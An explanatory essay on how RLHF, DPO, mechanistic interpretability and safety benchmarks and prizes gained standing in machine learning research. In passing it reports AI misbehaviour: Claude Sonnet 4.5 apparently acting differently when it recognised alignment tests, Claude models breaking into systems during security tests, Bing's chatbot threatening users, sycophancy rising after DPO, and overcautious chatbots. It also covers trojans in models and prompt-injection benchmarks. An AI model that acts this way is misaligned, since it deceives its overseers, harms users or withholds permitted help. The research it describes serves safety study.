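OpenAI's alignment team later applied RLHF to GPT-3, the company's largest language model at the time. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's own. They used about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune the model on sample answers, 33,000 to train a reward model on the rankings, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so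 each ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Given a prompt in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT began the story.

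Most of the test prompts came from people who were using early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results changed little when Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or when they had the outputs judged by contractors who had supplied no training data.

The improvements in safety were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 if the prompt asked it to be respectful, and about the same amount otherwise. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and when someone asked for toxic text, it produced more, because it was better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

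They also made a business case for alignment. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, a company would get more for its money by aligning its existing models than by training bigger ones.

### ChatGPT and a simpler method

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in a similar way, in November 2022. It quickly became the best-known AI product, which gave other companies an obvious reason to learn RLHF. But the method was awkward to use because a laboratory had to train a separate reward model and then run a reinforcement learning algorithm that was often unstable. As a result, few universities could study it at a realistic scale.

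*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and five colleagues, removed both requirements. For any given reward model, there is an exact formula for the best language model that the third step could produce. It multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, one can turn this formula around to get the score from the probabilities:

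r(A) = β × ln(new probability of A / old probability of A) + a constant

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting these scores into the preference formula gives a prediction based only on the language model's own probabilities. Suppose β is 1, and training has made answer A twice as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The gap between their scores is ln 2 − ln 0.5 = ln 4, so the implied probability that people will prefer A is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, as though it were its own reward model. In tests on summaries, short dialogues and the tone of film reviews, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did about as well as RLHF or better.

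NeurIPS accepted 3,540 papers in 2023 and named the DPO paper one of two runners-up for its outstanding paper awards (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, wrote in a newsletter that he wanted to give the paper's authors a standing ovation (*Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*). DPO had given academics an inexpensive experiment and a short formula to improve on, much as the norm ball had done for adversarial robustness, and variants soon followed.

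Preference training is now one of several training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists the usual order as imitation of good answers, then preference training by RLHF or DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics problems or runs tests on its code. *WildTrace* (2026) also names fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual methods. Small developers use preference training too. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports training a small model on about 18,000 preference pairs with a version of DPO that corrects for answer length. Large companies publish less about their methods, so the record is best for open models.

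The preferences used in training also no longer have to come from people. For part of the training of OLMo 3, an open model, developers produced 125,000 pairs of answers by treating a large model's answer as the better one and a much smaller model's as the worse one. Other developers ask a language model to judge which answer is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that such judgments are easy to collect in bulk but may carry over the judge's biases.

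### What "alignment" came to mean

The name for this research changed while the method spread. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the term "alignment" goes back to a 2014 essay in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the risks of AI smarter than people, adopted the term soon afterwards. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had been writing about "AI control" and later switched to "alignment".

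*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, April 2018) defines an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believed the person wanted apples. On this definition, giving a model more knowledge makes it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Ouyang and colleagues needed a measurable definition of alignment, which they said had long been vaguely defined. They borrowed the view that an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless, and measured helpfulness mainly by what contractors preferred. A model can satisfy contractors better by knowing more or writing better, so the results largely did not distinguish a model's motives from its ability.

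Later papers use the word "alignment" even more broadly. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) calls factual errors a main alignment concern for language models. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) includes rewards for correct logic among its alignment methods. In these papers, the word covers most of what developers do to a model after its initial training.

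*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to political slogans that everyone can support because nobody has said what they mean. It found the word used for matching a model to people's wishes, motives, expectations, social norms or values, and for preventing catastrophe. Developers have to be more specific when they write instructions for the people who compare a model's answers, because they must decide which behaviour counts as good and whose opinion settles it. Kirk and colleagues want developers to state those decisions openly. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers and contractors made the decisions. The contractors were mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

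Some people in AI safety think that companies took the word "alignment" from them. Christiano disputed this in the LessWrong discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*. Russell and MIRI both defined alignment more broadly than preventing extinction, and Christiano blamed the confusion on a community that was bad at defining its terms. Another participant objected that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions is plainly a gain in capabilities. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand an instruction improves its capabilities, while training it to follow an instruction it already understands is alignment. The distinction is clear in principle, but RLHF does both at once and nobody reports them separately.

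In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. They object to limiting the field to catastrophic risks or treating it as a branch of safety engineering. How the field is defined influences which projects get priority and which experts governments consult. Their survey of research on reducing harm includes RLHF and DPO.

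Their definition includes fairness and privacy, which the catastrophic view treats as marginal. It is less useful for classifying RLHF, because it depends on a project's aims. The same algorithm is safety research when used to make a model refuse to help with a weapon, and ordinary product development when used to make a model write livelier advertisements. Authors describe their own aims, and once "alignment" carries prestige, they have a reason to overstate how much their work is about alignment.

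### Did it speed up AI?

In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the decision to develop RLHF. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He argues that someone had to get the basic method working first, and that more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a person who could not have judged the answer alone, and developers train them on the person's verdicts.

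Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of that effect.

Part of the disagreement turned out to be a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting total investment in AI, of $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT might have raised that by 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much this sped up the arrival of very powerful AI. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed that the release had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks, because more of the new money would go directly into building such systems. Both guesses are about ChatGPT as a whole,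 and the share due to RLHF would be smaller.

Their disagreement depended mainly on whether OpenAI could have built an equally successful chatbot without RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and gave more credit for the chatbot's success to a stronger underlying model and a website that anyone could use. Habryka thought that imitation gave developers too little control over what a chatbot would say. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot (also known as Sydney) began insulting and threatening users. Habryka took this as evidence for his view because Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess. The InstructGPT experiments slightly favour Habryka's view, since contractors preferred models trained on comparisons to models trained only to imitate, but the experiments didn't measure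 how many customers the difference attracted.

They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the same work. Christiano argued that John Schulman, who led the ChatGPT team, would have built something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other laboratory with a similar system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

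If rivals were certain to develop RLHF soon anyway, the early research did little harm but also less good. Christiano partly agrees. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on models the size of GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. Christiano had expected debate to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it eventually needed.

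Christiano also rejects the idea that any improvement to RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. Critics of "safetywashing", the practice of presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety, make a similar point. Other researchers have since tried to measure this practice.

### Status from paying customers

Nobody set up a prize, benchmark or conference track to make RLHF respectable. NeurIPS published the 2017 paper in its ordinary programme, and the results were on robotics tasks and games that reviewers already knew. OpenAI and DeepMind had paid for the research years before they could sell anything based on it, so company jobs came before the area's growth. ChatGPT then gave every AI company a reason to hire people who understood the method. The award for DPO came a year later, when the area had already grown. Commercial demand raised the standing of RLHF faster than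 most of the efforts that raised the standing of robustness or fairness.

But customers reward the alignment research whose benefits they can see. They notice at once if a chatbot ignores their question, but are less likely to notice if it agrees with them when they are wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured this tendency at each stage of training a small version of OLMo 3. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed, so the developers' use of the standard method made a recognised alignment problem worse. Human raters' liking for flattery can't fully explain the increase, because many of the training pairs matched a large model's response against a small model's.

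Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on improving current models did not directly address problems that would appear only in systems more capable than people. RLHF depends on someone being able to tell which answer is better. If a model writes a proof or a program that its raters can't follow, they may prefer a convincing mistake. Research on supervising such models, known as scalable oversight, has had no product like ChatGPT to make its value obvious.

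The association with chatbots may even count against it. Christiano has worried that if companies present bland, overcautious chatbots as the great success of alignment, people who find them annoying will turn against alignment as a whole. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper shares this worry but thinks it would be a mistake to respond by treating work on today's systems as unrelated to the larger risks.

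## Mechanistic interpretability: status gained outside the conferences

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Paying customers made RLHF respectable, but for years nobody sold anything based on interpretability, and most of its researchers wrote web articles and forum posts instead of submitting to the main conferences. ICML hosted a workshop on the subject in July 2024. That year Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, said it was the topic that most excited incoming PhD students.

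### Web articles before workshops

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Most interpretability research on images at the time used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, and critics had shown that these maps could mislead. Olah wanted to distinguish the more ambitious project of working out from a network's weights what its neurons compute. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, called its activation.

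Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. They have published their work there mainly on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* website. One early result concerned induction heads, small parts of a model that help it continue a pattern. Given the text ABABA, they find an earlier A and lead the model to predict B, the letter that followed it.

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people in this community mostly shared their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in alignment opposed publishing it at all because they feared it would help others build more capable models.

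Many newcomers had no background in machine learning. A common way in was ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that has paired early-career researchers with mentors since 2021. Its applications rose about 20-fold in three years, the AI news site Transformer reported in December 2025 (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). MATS covers other safety topics too, so only part of that growth reflects interest in interpretability. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, gave interpretability research millions of dollars. Student societies at leading universities discussed it over free meals.

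Conference recognition came later. ICLR accepted a few papers from this community in 2023, ICML held its workshop in 2024, and NeurIPS hosted another in 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in a peer-reviewed journal that September. Company jobs, grants and mentoring were in place before the first of these workshops, so the workshops can't have started the growth. The boom in language models also helped, because it gave many more people a reason to wonder how such models work.

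### Splitting a network into features

Interpretability researchers had long struggled with neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns.

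A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those patterns. It approximates a layer's activations, *x*, by adding up directions *d*ᵢ of length 1, which researchers call features. Each is multiplied by a strength *f*ᵢ of zero or more. Training makes this quantity small:

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ × Σ *f*ᵢ

The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 whenever a text mentions a bridge. Two features that each copy one neuron could reproduce these activations with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours one feature for bridges.

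In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* and split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. On a 14-point scale for how well a person could explain them, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

In May 2024 Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The company let the public talk to a version of Claude with this feature fixed at a very high strength, which made it bring up the bridge in almost every answer. People posted the funniest replies online. *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, could assume listeners had seen them when it explained what a feature is.

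The demonstration showed that a commercial model contains directions that people can recognise, and that turning one up changes the model's behaviour in the way its label predicts. It left open whether the model itself computes with these features. It also left open whether the list was complete, which mattered a great deal to researchers who hoped to make a model safe by checking every feature for signs of deception. Nobody yet knew whether features were better than simpler tools for any practical task.

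### A technical label and a social one

By 2024 many researchers were unsure what made interpretability "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use:

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
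| Narrow cultural | Any research by people from the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

In a 2019 paper, language-processing researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to find grammatical information in a model's activations. Their work is mechanistic in both broad senses and in neither narrow one. Neel Nanda, who now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the area "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as a mechanistic technique, but he did not count the paper he credited with inventing it as mechanistic. Two other groups had used the technique on neural networks in 2020.

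Language-processing researchers had their own venues for similar work. The BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and was immediately popular. ACL, the field's leading conference, added an interpretability track in 2020. But machine learning researchers mostly thought of language as an application. In 2020, more than three times as many ICML papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. A track at ACL therefore did little for a topic's standing at ICML.

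The established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods when they began studying language models. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for ignoring about five years of work on its topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

There are several replies to this complaint, some of which Saphra and Wiegreffe make themselves, though both come from language processing:

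- The approach was new in computer vision, where it started, and its pioneers moved into language without meeting the people already there.
- Some of the results were new. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them cooperate.
- The neglect went both ways, because many language-processing researchers did not know that the forums existed.
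- ACL restricted preprints until 2024, which put off people used to posting their results at once.

Nanda conceded at a 2023 BlackboxNLP panel that mechanistic researchers still weren't using the specialised language-processing venues, though they had begun submitting to the main conferences. Most of the movement was in the other direction, as many established researchers started to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the reasons bluntly: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." If they are right, the name had become valuable regardless of the method behind it.

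### Losing to simpler methods

Google DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved the usual scores, which measure how closely a given number of features reproduces the activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda doubts that the team learned much in the first half of 2024, because nobody could say what a better score was good for.

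*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, describes how the team then tried a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts used kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. One detector was a linear probe, which multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. The other could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected this restriction to help, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns. But the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks, while a probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt and distinctly worse on new ones. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

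In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result over many more datasets. They focused on hard cases, such as scarce or mislabelled training examples. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare against. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were coauthors, so this result is not fully independent of DeepMind's finding.

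*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later paper at ICML 2026, tested the autoencoders more directly by using artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real networks may be easier or harder, but the result shows that an autoencoder can account for most of the variation and still miss nearly all the features.

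Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions people drew from DeepMind's test. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, so the test mostly measured whether detectors work better when they rely on few concepts. A fairer test, in Marks's view, would let a person use the features' meanings. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They switched off the features that looked related to gender, without needing any data labelled by gender. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well.

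One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the harmful-intent test was only part of the case. Other practical attempts had failed, the features had many known defects, and the few successes seemed contrived. The two sides agreed more than this exchange suggests. Marks granted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should now be disappointed. Nanda still rates autoencoders highly for suggesting explanations when researchers have no idea what a model is doing, but simpler methods work better when they already know which concept they are looking for.

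In December 2025 the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed judging each project by its progress on a measurable task related to safety. They took work at Anthropic as their example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it took the tests again. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers needed neither an autoencoder nor a detailed account of how the model works.

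### Did companies and funders create the fashion?

Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". A commenter under the DeepMind announcement, apparently Hendrycks, thanks Nanda for changing course openly, calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and accuses the AI safety community of a "genius worship culture" centred on Olah.

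Some of this fits the record. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups to Anthropic's 2023 article on features, all from 2024, and funders did pay for much of the training. But students may also have chosen the topic because they could study it cheaply on small models and it produced visible results. The record doesn't show how many would have chosen something else without the grants. Hendrycks also has a stake in the argument, because he coauthored the paper Belinkov criticised. That paper promotes a rival approach, which studies a model's overall patterns of activity without first breaking them into parts.

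Defenders of the research mostly answer that partial understanding has already been useful. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that the ambitious goals still look far out of reach, but they do not rule them out or ask others to stop. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, points in *On Optimism for Interpretability* to the circuits and orderly structures that researchers have found in language and image models. Another commenter criticized the DeepMind team from the opposite side, arguing that people who choose projects for their likely impact within ten years will miss fundamental discoveries, whose uses nobody can predict.

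### Back to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original Circuits articles and is now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. According to the essay, researchers including Cammarata and Olah misread the early evidence for superposition. The two had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and assumed that later neurons would put it back together, but none did.

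Cammarata proposes that a neuron which seems to do unrelated jobs usually started with one job and spread to related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons, though it used weaker tools on an older model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and doesn't think a single score matters much, but included one because early readers asked for it.

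In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied the technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied in a different Qwen model, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

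Eighteen days later, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the first test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. For each word or word fragment, the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% against 37.9%), but a much larger number of them (286,000 against 14,000). Someone tracing a single step of the large model's output would therefore still have to examine hundreds of thousands of neurons. This doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, which is about how many jobs a neuron has. The group plans to test that next.

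In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron responds both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In Part 2, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so even if neurons are easy to interpret, they may not be the best tool for a known task.

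Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim at fully understanding networks by decomposing them, and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Another is that Claude models have broken into real systems during security tests, and investigators want to know what the models were representing internally at the time. Interpretability has thus become more useful to companies just as the two best-known teams have put aside the goal that first attracted people to it.

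### Speed, and the comparisons nobody asked for

Informal publishing let researchers share results that conferences seldom accept. DeepMind's team posted its negative results even though it did not think they would make a good paper. Anthropic regularly releases small findings. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) ask readers to treat these like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Critics can also respond quickly. Marks and the DeepMind researchers argued in public about what a test meant, and inneratom-ai answered a technical paper in less time than a conference takes to assign reviewers.

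The main drawback was missing comparisons. About 17 months passed between Anthropic's article on features and DeepMind's report that a linear probe did better than sparse autoencoders, although linear probes were already well known and took little compute. Language-processing researchers had made a similar mistake earlier. By 2019 they had found that some of their probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, and they had begun to insist on proper baselines. A reviewer who remembered this would probably have asked for baselines for sparse autoencoders too.

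Ordinary review at a main conference might not have helped. ICLR accepted a paper on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and colleagues in 2024, a year before the negative results on them. Reviewers at these conferences had also accepted adversarial defences that didn't work. The newcomers lost more by having little contact with researchers at BlackboxNLP and ACL, who had spent years working out how probes can mislead.

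## Benchmarks and prizes made to draw researchers into safety

Interpretability became popular with hardly any prizes or leaderboards. Dan Hendrycks, who has called the surge of interest in it misguided, thought safety researchers would do better to use the incentives machine learning already had. From 2021, he and a few collaborators described safety problems in terms the field would recognise. Between 2022 and 2025, they and other groups offered about $650,000 in prizes for work on these problems.

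### Starting with a metric

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out the strategy in 2022, in a series of posts on what they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They observed that machine learning researchers are very good at improving whatever they can measure, so anyone who wants their help should give them a safety problem with a score. They added that safety research shouldn't make models more capable in general, and that researchers should show by measurement that theirs doesn't. They also argued that technical work isn't enough, because accidents also depend on regulation, competition and an organisation's attitude to safety.

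They also argued that datasets and people outlast methods. New techniques in machine learning regularly make old ones useless, so someone worried about AI in 2009 could hardly have invented a safety method that still worked in 2022. But that person could have built a dataset, or recruited students who would be professors with their own students by 2022.

One reader objected that theorists had predicted several kinds of failure before anyone saw them in real systems, and that attention from machine learning researchers wouldn't automatically lead to progress. Woodside replied that mathematical theory had done little to advance deep learning, so it would probably do little for safety either.

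The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks and Woodside drafted in the same year, recommends that a benchmark report one number, with an obvious worst and best score. Current models should do badly on it, but its creators should show that a new method can do better. It should need no human judges, who are slow and expensive, and it should have a few thousand test questions so that researchers can detect a small improvement. If a model gets about half the answers right, chance alone typically moves its score by 5 percentage points on a test of 100 questions, but by only 1 point on a test of 2,500.

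One serious defect can make a benchmark fail. If a benchmark needs six qualities and has an independent 80% chance of having each, it has only a 26% chance (0.8^6) of having all six. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, which fits the finding by Koch and colleagues that a few datasets get most of the use.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had already listed problems that could be made into benchmarks. They sorted them into four areas:

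- robustness to attacks and rare events
- monitoring, which includes finding hidden functions in a model
- alignment
- "systemic safety", such as using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for colleagues who might dismiss talk of human extinction, so it argues from engineering. It cites a report that about 75% of the decisions that most affect a system's safety come early in its development. It adds that competition can lead companies to take shortcuts, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks and Woodside planned to make the case from existential risk separately, in a series of posts in 2022. The paper's coauthors also included respected researchers in the field, such as John Schulman of OpenAI.

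### The competitions

The organisers of a 2022 NeurIPS workshop believed it was the first at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly, according to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. Getting a workshop was a modest honour, since NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 proposals that year (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). The organisers offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. The second set of prizes paid researchers for what they wrote about their work, so they could win one without changing what they studied.

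Entrants to the Trojan Detection Challenge, also at NeurIPS in 2022, had to produce new results. A trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. For example, a facial recognition system might work normally but admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made 1,210 submissions. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes, worth about $50,000.

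In the main track, teams had to identify which networks in a set contained trojans. Their score was the probability that their detector rated a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The best existing detector scored 73.7% and the winner 99.98%, partly by computing simple statistics on the weights in each layer. In another track, teams built trojans that reduced standard detectors to roughly the level of guessing. The organisers used one team's method to make new networks, and two teams then detected the trojans perfectly. Locating the trigger within an image was much harder. The winner's guesses overlapped with the true position by 28.4%, up from 6.6%.

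The metric for the trojan-hiding track was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing a detector's score as low as possible, even below 50%. A detector that scores 30% is as useful as one that scores 70%, because a defender can reverse its predictions. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winners still beat the earlier methods after allowing for this.

The near-perfect scores also came under favourable conditions. Contestants could learn from 1,000 labelled networks made in the same way as the test networks, and all of these networks were fairly small image classifiers. A company checking a downloaded language model has no comparable set of labelled examples. The 2023 contest included language models and drew over 125 teams and 3,400 submissions, according to the Center for AI Safety. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how difficult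 it was to tell the triggers that the organisers had planted from unintended ones.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Such failures matter for safety because companies can't fix them just by building larger models. In one winning task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typing error such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models were more likely to correct the error. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. They received 99 entries and judged that none deserved the grand prize or a second prize, but gave eleven third prizes, worth about $55,000.

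Most of the winning trends held across models from several companies, including some that contestants could not test. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered on six of the eleven tasks in still larger models, and that no task showed a steady decline when the prompt included one worked example. Researchers kept using the idea, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built new tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

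In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety launched SafeBench, a competition that awarded prizes for creating benchmarks rather than for scoring well on them. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided $250,000. The competition drew nearly 100 entries. Three of the eight winners received $50,000 each, and the other five received $20,000 each (Center for AI Safety, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, second half). Government institutes and Anthropic have used Cybench, one of the top winners, to test how well models carry out hacking exercises.

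SafeBench mostly rewarded people and topics that already had some standing. Entrants could submit an existing paper if it had come out after the launch (*$250K in Prizes*). AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection that won a first prize, had already appeared at NeurIPS (Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*). Cybench came from a Stanford team that included computer science professors Percy Liang and Dan Boneh (Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*). Six of the eight winners measure dangerous abilities or attacks on models. The two closest to alignment, Poser and the Situational Awareness Dataset, received $40,000 between them.

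Companies can outspend these prizes. Amazon sponsored each team in a 2025 AI security tournament with $250,000, as much as SafeBench awarded in total, plus cloud computing credits (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Some teams attacked AI coding models and others defended them. Amazon penalised defenders whose models refused too many harmless requests, so a team couldn't win by refusing everything.

### What is a prize worth?

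In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model of the cost-effectiveness of the 2022 trojan contest, the NeurIPS workshop and a social event at NeurIPS. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is roughly a year of work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. For each participant, the model adds up the following over a 60-year period:

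research time × seniority × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI

A professor counts as ten scientists, and a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans counts as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

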